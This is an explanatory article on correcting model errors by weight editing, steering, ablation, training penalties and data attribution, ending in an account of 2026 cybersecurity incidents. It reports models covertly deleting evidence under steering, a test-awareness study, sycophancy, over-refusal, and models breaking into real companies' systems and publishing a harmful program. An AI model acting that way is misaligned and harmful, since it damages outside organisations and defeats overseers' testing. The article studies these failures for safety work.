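In OpenAI's experiment with bridges, researchers altered one signal inside a model to change which quotation mark it wrote. Engineers hope to correct bad decisions in the same way, by finding the part of the network that caused the error and changing only that part. They can change the weights, which affects every later decision, or the activations, which affects only the runs in which they intervene.

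### What a repair has to show

Suppose the lender wants its loan model to stop penalising applicants from the marked district. An engineer tries three changes and tests each one on three people: the first applicant; her neighbour, who has the same debt ratio but two late payments; and the second applicant, who lives outside the district and has three late payments.

| Change | First applicant | Neighbour | Second applicant |
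|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5, refuse | 3.0, refuse | 1.4, refuse |
| Halve the district's weight | 1.0, approve | 1.5, refuse | 1.4, refuse |
| Delete h₂ | 0, approve | 0, approve | 0.9, approve |
| Set the district's weight to zero | 0, approve | 0, approve | 1.4, refuse |

Every change gets the first applicant her loan. But if the engineer only halves the weight, the model still refuses the neighbour, whom it would approve at any other address. If she deletes h₂, the model wrongly approves the second applicant too, as in the earlier example. A repair therefore has to fix the original error, get related cases right, and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. Re-running only the disputed application tests just the first of these requirements.

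### Rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which rewrites a single fact in a language model's weights. They first had to find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. Give the model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations. It predicts "Seattle".
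2. Run it again, adding random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its value from the first run.

If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, the restored activation carries information that the answer depends on. The measure is

indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise).

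Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a middle layer's activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

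They tested this by rewriting facts there. The second weight matrix of an MLP, W, can act as a memory. It receives a list of numbers k, the key, which represents the subject, and returns a value v = Wk, which represents what the model knows about that subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes its key k\* by averaging over a set of short texts that end in its name. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model predict "Paris", and replaces W with

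Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. The added term is a rank-one matrix, which is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Of all matrices that return v\* for k\*, Ŵ changes the other stored values least.

The formula also shows where side effects come from. If we leave out C, the value for any other key k changes by

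(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\* · k) / (k\* · k\*).

A landmark whose key does not overlap with the Space Needle's keeps its old value. If the last fraction is 0.3, a landmark gets 30 per cent of the change towards Paris. Including C reduces this side effect by making the edit rely less on directions that many keys share.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, because a model might already have learned a true one. The table gives their results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The last column shows how often it still gave the right answer the higher probability for similar subjects.

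| Method | Original wording | Reworded | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After one layer was fine-tuned on the new statement, the model also gave the new answer for many subjects it did not apply to. Limiting the weight changes prevented this, but the edit then often failed when the wording changed. ROME came close to meeting all three conditions.

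ROME's edits were less convincing when the model wrote freely. After an edit that made medicine the physicist Pierre Curie's field, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models guess plausible new facts that are likely to be false. Edits also work in only one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's famous landmark. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to maintain models.

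### Where a fact is and where to edit it

ROME's success seemed to show that locating a fact reveals where to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this separately for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They measured an edit's success as

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. A rise from 0.20 to 0.92, for example, scores 0.90. If tracing showed where to edit, the score should be higher for facts with a strong tracing effect at the edited layer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

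Hase and colleagues found that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer they tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But they found much the same with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, where the choice of layer explained less of the variation. Tracing still explained at most a further 3.2 per cent.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model stores in other layers, because each layer adds to a running total. Similarly, the engineer could leave h₂ in the loan model alone and add a new unit that subtracts 2.5 from the score of everyone in the marked district. The first applicant would get her loan, even though the penalty came from h₂. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that someone has found the cause of a decision, and knowing the cause does not determine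 where to edit.

Tracing was still useful in designing ROME because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. But it was not a good guide to the best layer to edit for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues studied only short factual prompts and fairly small models, so the results might differ for other kinds of knowledge.

### Side effects and newer methods

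An edit can pass tests on similar subjects and still damage abilities those tests don't cover. Barez and colleagues report that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can edit many facts at once, had substantial side effects on models' general capabilities. Newer methods, such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit, have largely reduced these effects and made edits more effective. If existing knowledge uses only some of the available directions, the formula for side effects implies that an edit confined to the others will barely disturb it, which may explain how side effects can be reduced.

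Other methods remove a whole concept instead of replacing one fact. PISCES, which Barez and colleagues describe, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for the unwanted concept, such as biological toxins. It then finds the columns of an MLP's output matrix that contain those features and rewrites the columns with the features' strengths made negative. Accuracy on questions about the concept falls to near chance, while general abilities remain. Fine-tuning a model to refuse such questions often only suppresses the knowledge, and later training can bring it back.

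Precise editing also makes it easier to insert false information without anyone noticing. One possible defence is to look for signs of the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of a ROME edit can help investigators identify the edited layer, and how the changed weights can be used to identify the type of fact involved.

### Steering and ablation

Steering leaves the weights alone. While the model runs, the engineer replaces its activations h at some layer with

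h + αw, where w = average of h with the behaviour − average of h without it.

The number α sets the correction's strength, and a value of zero turns it off. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who fainted to go to hospital, then gives in when the patient insists it was only stress. To build w, a researcher would collect pairs of statements, one about standing by an honest assessment and the other about changing it to please the user. Adding w should make the chatbot less likely to give in.

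Adding or subtracting a fixed direction changes the activations for every input, including those that need no correction. In the invented network that stores three facts about an applicant in two activations, (1, 0) represents an address in the marked district and (−0.5, 0.87) represents a late payment. An engineer who wants the network to ignore addresses could subtract (1, 0) from the activations. For an applicant with both facts, this turns (0.5, 0.87) into (−0.5, 0.87), which correctly represents a late payment alone. But for an applicant who has a late payment and lives outside the district, it produces (−1.5, 0.87), so a later layer reads his late payment at a strength of 1.5 instead of 1, making his record look worse than it is.

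Ablating the address feature avoids this, because ablation removes the feature only where it is active. Another weakness of steering is that a direction built from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend combining steering with other methods, though they consider it currently more effective than editing knowledge in the weights.

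### Removing gender from a job classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used ablation to correct a classifier that had learned the wrong rule. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the right answer as well as profession did.

Their method, SHIFT, has a person decide what the classifier may use:

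1. Find the circuit of features behind the classifier's answers.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the job.
3. Ablate the features that are not.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still ablated.

The researchers judged 55 of the circuit's 67 features irrelevant, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is the percentage of the classifier's answers that matched the person's gender under the old association, where 50 per cent means no connection. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

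| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT and compares accuracy after the ablation with accuracy before it and with that of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A natural way to combine the three figures is

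share of the gap closed = (A after − A before) / (A ideal − A before).

In Marks and colleagues' classifier, ablation alone raises overall accuracy from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, which closes 86 per cent of the gap to 93.0 per cent. It closes 76 per cent of the gap for the worst group, so an average can hide errors that remain for the people a repair is meant to help.

SHIFT did this without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, which most other methods would have needed. It had to use features because the researchers found almost none of the individual neurons interpretable enough to judge. But the researchers had created the gender bias themselves, so they knew what to look for. The language model was also tiny, with 70 million weights. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses SHIFT as a baseline, testing it on the same kind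 of biographies with three language models.

People's judgements about features can also make a classifier worse. In *FIND* (2020), an earlier study of the same idea, crowdworkers viewed word clouds of a classifier's features and voted on which to keep. This reduced gender bias in a classifier of biographies but unexpectedly increased it on two datasets of abusive comments, where many features detected phrases that were both abusive and related to gender. One annotator then disabled every feature that involved gender words, an average of 18 out of 30, and bias fell on nearly every measure. Removing these features could make the classifier worse at detecting abuse, because they help with that task too.

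### Steering a model that suspects a test

Developers can also use steering to correct a test rather than a model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 scenarios in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. It never did, but in over 80 per cent of cases it said that it might be in a test. The result therefore did not show how the model would behave if it did not suspect a test.

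Anthropic's researchers built directions for evaluation awareness and steered the model away from them. Some came from pairs of prompts, one saying the AI was being tested and the other saying it was talking to a user. Others were sparse-autoencoder features, including one for fake or suspicious content. Steering away from any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. With some directions, the model also began to misbehave in up to 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios, though for most the rate was 5 per cent or less. Steering with ten random features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the strength of the disturbance alone was probably not the cause.

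In one scenario, the model had shared company secrets with students and learned that a maintenance window would let it delete the files unnoticed. The unsteered model refused to delete them, but the steered model did so without discussing the decision. This lack of discussion is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering might simply have degraded the model's reasoning. The steering directions might also have captured some of the model's ethics, not just its awareness of tests, although the prompts did not mention good or bad conduct.

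Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent in scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Without any steering, the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the original 100 scenarios and over 40 per cent of the sabotage ones. Suspicion of being tested therefore seems to explain only part of the newer model's good behaviour. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026, it found that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

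In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda considers the Sonnet 4.5 study an example for the field to follow, partly because its method was so crude. The researchers made the test more informative by subtracting the difference between the activations on two prompts, without having to trace how the model recognises tests.

### Do features beat simpler methods?

If simpler ways of controlling a model work, the effort of finding features needs a justification. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches by trying to bring 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answers of two Gemma models. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

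They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. Each detection figure in the table is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning, best version | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
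| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by training only small additions to the weights. Prompting beat every kind of steering on average, and stronger steering always made the model worse at following the user's instruction. Choosing the feature that best detected a concept raised the detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Hase and colleagues similarly found that the best place to read a fact in a model is not necessarily the best place to change it.

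Wu and colleagues attribute part of the features' poor performance to their automatically generated labels, which often describe single words and miss broader concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and scored close to LoRA on the same benchmark. This was a large improvement, although LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

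Prompting may have an advantage in AxBench because it is easy to ask a model to mention a bridge. It is harder to remove an influence that the model does not report, and if a model already represents a situation as a test, a prompt denying this may not change that. Barez and colleagues add that instructions can lose their effect in long conversations and that attackers can bypass them. These are reasons to change activations or weights, but not necessarily through features. In AxBench, steering with the difference between two average activations worked better than steering with features, and it needs no autoencoder.

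Features have also worked less well than hoped in detection. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind hoped they would help detect harmful intent in user prompts unlike the training examples. Plain probes did better, and the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple alternatives could match sparse autoencoders even at spotting misleading correlations, the kind of problem that SHIFT addresses. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

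One possible reason is that autoencoders often fail to find the features a network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. The reconstruction score alone therefore greatly overstated how accurately these autoencoders had identified the features.

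According to Nanda, sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations that nobody expected, but they do worse than probes and simple steering directions when the researcher already knows which concept to detect or change. Most of these results fit that distinction. A lender that suspects that its model uses addresses should therefore start by varying the address or training a probe. Autoencoder features are more useful if the lender knows only that some refusals look wrong, or has no examples that separate the bad reason from the good one.

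### Choosing the right feature

Researchers who have a list of features still need to find out which of them affect the decision, and several can look alike. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both respond to "green" and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

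The two features differed in which later features they connected to. The one that mattered connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other connected to features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature made the model answer with the code for blue.

To see whether such connections help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one in each group changed the model's answer on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the score was

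(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1),

where 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5. With only the texts that most strongly activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457. This rose in accuracy to a score of 0.381 when it could also see the later features, and to 0.355 when it saw the words that each feature directly promoted as well. The researchers had chosen features that were hard to tell apart, so ordinary cases may be easier. Still, the usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing, and even the best result left the problem "far from solved". An engineer has to test each candidate by intervening on it.

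### Letting experts correct a model

The people best placed to notice a wrong decision often know nothing about features. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a 2026 research agenda by Barez, proposes a system that would let them correct a model in ordinary language. In its main example, a model tells a family doctor that a patient's fatigue suggests iron deficiency. The doctor asks why, and learns that the model relied on how common the condition is in the patient's age group. She replies, correctly, that this patient belongs to a subgroup where the assumption fails.

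A software agent would turn her objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals and look for the features or circuits responsible. It would compare several interventions, predict their side effects, make the least harmful one permanent, and report what it had changed. It would also have to check that the model could still diagnose iron deficiency in other patients. Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, not by whether users find them satisfying.

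The agenda sets out research questions and planned experiments, not a finished system. Comparing several interventions makes sense because Hase and colleagues' finding suggests that the best place to correct an error may not be where the agent locates it. Side effects will be hard to predict while researchers struggle to predict which of four similar features will change a single answer.

Permanent corrections also spread the expert's own mistakes. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. Barez treats this diagnosis as overly pessimistic and proposes steering the model to give more weight to the flight and to jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight can also indicate a blood clot in the lungs, which needs urgent treatment. Making the model favour jet lag could therefore endanger later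 patients with the same symptoms, even if it satisfied the doctor who requested the correction.

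## Correcting the training that produced the error

Setting the district's weight to zero repairs the loan model only until the lender retrains it. If the new records still show many defaults in that district, training will produce much the same weight again. A lasting repair has to change the data or the training procedure, which is easier if someone knows what in the training produced the bad rule.

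### The horse and the photographer's tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare programs for recognising horses, cars, boats and 17 other kinds of object. One of the better programs was a Fisher vector classifier, which is not a neural network. It summarises the statistics of small patches of an image and takes a weighted sum of those statistics. On horses it scored 80.5 per cent, almost level with a deep neural network's 81.6.

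Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared what the two programs relied on using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through a model's calculation to divide the output among the pixels, and the shares can be shown as colours in a heat map. The neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. The test photographs had them too, so the classifier's score did not reveal the problem.

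The researchers then edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was actually responding to the questioners' facial expressions.

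The neural network also relied on a false cue. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. The padding on aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only after a program sorted the heat maps into clusters, which showed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several very different ways.

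### Penalising the wrong reason

Once someone has found a false cue, they can make it costly for the model to use. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained networks to minimise

L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ².

The first term penalises wrong answers, where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. The second penalises reliance on irrelevant inputs. A person sets Aₙd to 1 if input d should not matter for example n, and the derivative measures how strongly the network's log-probabilities respond to that input. The third term keeps the weights θ small.

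Suppose two rules fit an image equally well. Under the first, the summed log-probabilities change at a rate of 2 with the brightness of a marked pixel, and under the second they don't change. With λ₁ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.1 × 2² = 0.4 to the first rule's loss, so training favours the second. To correct a neural network that relied on the horse tag, someone would mark the tag's pixels in the training photographs.

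Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training images right but only 55 per cent of the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares. People may not have to mark every image. In a simpler experiment, marks on 50 images, or 0.2 per cent of the data, were enough to make a network switch rules, as long as every batch of training examples included some of them.

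Developers normally choose the λ₁ that gives the best accuracy on examples held back from training, but if those examples also contain the false cue, this favours a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal.

The penalty works best when the cue occupies a definite region that someone can mark, unlike a sepia tone, which affects the whole image. Penalising one cue can also lead the model to rely on a related one. If the lender penalises any use of the district, but the form also records the branch where each person applied, the model can learn much the same rule from the branch.

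### Cues nobody was looking for

People can penalise a false cue only if they notice it, and experts studying heat maps had already missed the padding. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how often such cues go unnoticed. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images.

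To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added the cue to images the model had put in other classes and measured how often its answer changed to the cue's class. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if every such rate was below 10 per cent.

When the researchers knew the cue and made heat maps of images that contained it, the maps usually highlighted the tag or the stripes but did poorly with the blur. The maps also highlighted the tag to some extent for models that did not rely on it, so an analyst could raise a false alarm about a good model.

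They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some of the participants had been warned about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
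|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Even with a warning, only the people who saw scores for named concepts clearly rejected it, and those scores cover only concepts that someone has thought to define. Heat maps did lower the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4, so "ineffective" is a little harsh, but a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from installing the model. The students in the husky experiment did far better with LIME, perhaps because snow is conspicuous and every wolf photograph contained it.

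*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers more hope that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. It measures how much a method's explanations differ between faulty and sound models, but someone inspecting a single model usually has no sound version to compare it with.

### Scoring the training examples

Developers use training-data attribution to look for the training examples behind a behaviour. They score each example z by estimating how some measure φ of the behaviour, such as the probability of a certain answer, would change if they retrained the model without z. Computing the change exactly would take one retraining per example, which *Under the Influence* (2026) calls infeasible for large language models.

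Influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model instead:

influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the model's loss on z, and the gradient ∇ℓ(z) shows how that loss changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and describes how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying ∇ℓ(z) by −H⁻¹ shows how the weights would shift if training put slightly more emphasis on z. Multiplying that shift by ∇φ gives the resulting change in behaviour.

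Suppose a model has a single weight θ, its estimate of the default rate in a district, and trains on four borrowers, three of whom defaulted. If the loss for each borrower is ½(θ − outcome)², with an outcome of 1 for a default, training sets θ to 0.75. For one of the defaulters, the gradient is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. H is 4 and φ is θ, so her influence is 0.25/4 = 0.0625. Leaving her out should lower θ to about 0.69, while retraining on the other three borrowers gives 0.67. This approximation improves with more borrowers, because each then matters less.

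For a network with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a training text's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query's. This fits the finding that ROME's edits work in only one direction. Even with this approximation, the method still needs a separate gradient for every training example, with one entry per weight. *LoRIF* (2026) identifies storing or recomputing these gradients as a separate bottleneck.

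The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which *Under the Influence* notes rarely happens with neural networks. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors and unfinished training, but their most basic objection is that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

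Later work adjusts the scores. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) normalises them so that sentences with large gradients do not dominate. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), which looks for the training examples that lead a model to give harmful replies, compares only the directions of the gradients. A high score under any formula is a reason to suspect an example, and confirming the suspicion requires changing the data and training again. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this for parts of a network by changing the training data and checking the effect on the circuits that form.

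### Why Claude answered in Russian

Anthropic traced one fault to the model's training data without using influence scores. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in another language, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish, when the user had written only in English. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, and the obvious guess was that the word had prompted the switch.

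Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the model's activations with an NLA, which translates them into text. This text already referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so "vodka" could not have been the only cause.

They then examined five transcripts in which the model switched to a different language, and counted the languages named in the explanations. In each case, the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model began to write in it, while other foreign languages were hardly ever mentioned. The NLA was therefore unlikely to be inventing these references. The model seemed to have inferred, from very little evidence, that the user's native language was not English.

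The researchers suspected that the fixation came from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. To predict the language of such a reply, a model has to pick up whatever traces of the original language survive in the translated prompt. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

That is strong evidence, because the hypothesis predicted an odd and specific defect that the researchers had not yet seen. It is not conclusive, because they did not report retraining the model without those examples to see whether the switching stopped. A simple program could also have found the mismatched pairs by comparing the languages of each prompt and reply, but nobody had a reason to write one until the NLA's output gave them an idea of what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make a similar point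 about tools that answer questions, noting that it is hard to imagine what question would have led to the same discovery.

They report that NLAs also helped them trace a second fault to the training data. The model kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, to a maths problem, although its own working repeatedly led to 24.

### Screening data before training

It would be cheaper to catch bad examples before training on them. *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study by researchers working with Anthropic, proposes a way to do this for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers build a steering direction v for the trait by prompting a model to show it and then to avoid it. For a training example with prompt x and reply y, they let the model write its own reply y′ and calculate

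score = (h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) · v,

where h is the average activation over the reply. A high score means that the training reply lies further along the trait's direction than what the model would have written anyway, so training on it should strengthen the trait. Averaged over a dataset, the score predicted how much the trait grew after fine-tuning.

A developer must still name the trait in advance. A screen for sycophancy would probably have missed the mismatched translations, because answering in Russian is not sycophantic.

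### Repair without an explanation

With all these methods, developers try to find out what went wrong before changing the training. They could also test many kinds of training and keep whichever gives the best results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an AI agent that reduced sycophancy and other failures by fine-tuning, with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August, took this approach much further.

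They studied ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about half an hour, and see how the result scored on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

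share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined the shares using the geometric mean. Shares of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, give 0.6, while a method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks gets zero. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models and, for almost every failure, to simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

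The agents borrowed tools from interpretability, although they did not have to explain why a model deceived or flattered anyone and their methods were selected only by score. About 24 per cent of the 1,601 methods they proposed steered or edited activations, and the jailbreak methods commonly edited a direction associated with refusal. The winning method for sycophancy steered a copy of the model away from a sycophantic direction, then trained the model to imitate the copy. In a separate run that allowed imitation but not steering, the best method closed 18.7 per cent of the gap, compared with 26.4 per cent when steering was allowed. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be partly luck.

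This kind of steering requires only a direction that separates sycophantic answers from honest ones, not an explanation of why the model gives sycophantic answers. Even such a direction was unavailable in another experiment, in which Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and let it change only the training data. With about 2,400 examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's success, because the researchers measured it with the same kind of simulated conversations that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

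The work did depend on a partial diagnosis of another kind, which people had made when they built the benchmarks. A benchmark for "caving to a user's stated belief" already identifies the circumstance that triggers the failure. More than half of the methods trained on matched pairs of examples, such as the same question with and without pressure from the user, which in effect specify what should not affect the model's answer.

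Higher benchmark scores did not always mean better behaviour. Chen and colleagues rated four methods for deception in simulated conversations, where a lower rating is better. The untrained model got 7.5, a method in the middle of the benchmark ranking got 5.4, and the method with the best overall score got 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the top method was only slightly better than the middle one. The researchers treat this levelling off as an open question because they checked only four methods for each of the two failures. Training against any detector can teach a model to satisfy the detector without removing the fault.

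Side effects were easier to see. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the method with the best safety score, 48, made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The best method that passed every check scored 22. Without a check for needless refusals, the search would have selected the less helpful model and recorded it as safer.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is rare or nobody has built a benchmark for it. The horse classifier had a benchmark, but its test photographs contained the tag too. Once the heat map had exposed the tag, removing it would have made the test fair, and an automated search could then have worked on the problem. Replies in the wrong language are easy to count, so a search could probably have reduced them without anyone knowing the cause. But the mismatched translations would have stayed in the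 training data, and the next model trained on them might well have started answering in Russian too.

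## Two explanations of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents

A developer who misdiagnoses a failure may repair the wrong thing. In July 2026, Anthropic gave one explanation for why Claude models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. It gave a substantially different one in September, after its researchers had questioned the models, edited and re-run the transcripts, and read the models' activations.

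### Break-ins during a security exercise

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. It found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computers and find hidden information. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment gave them access.

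- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information in its intended target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name. In four separate runs, it broke into the company's systems and carried on after recognising that they were real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. The model used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
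- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

### The July explanation and the objection to it

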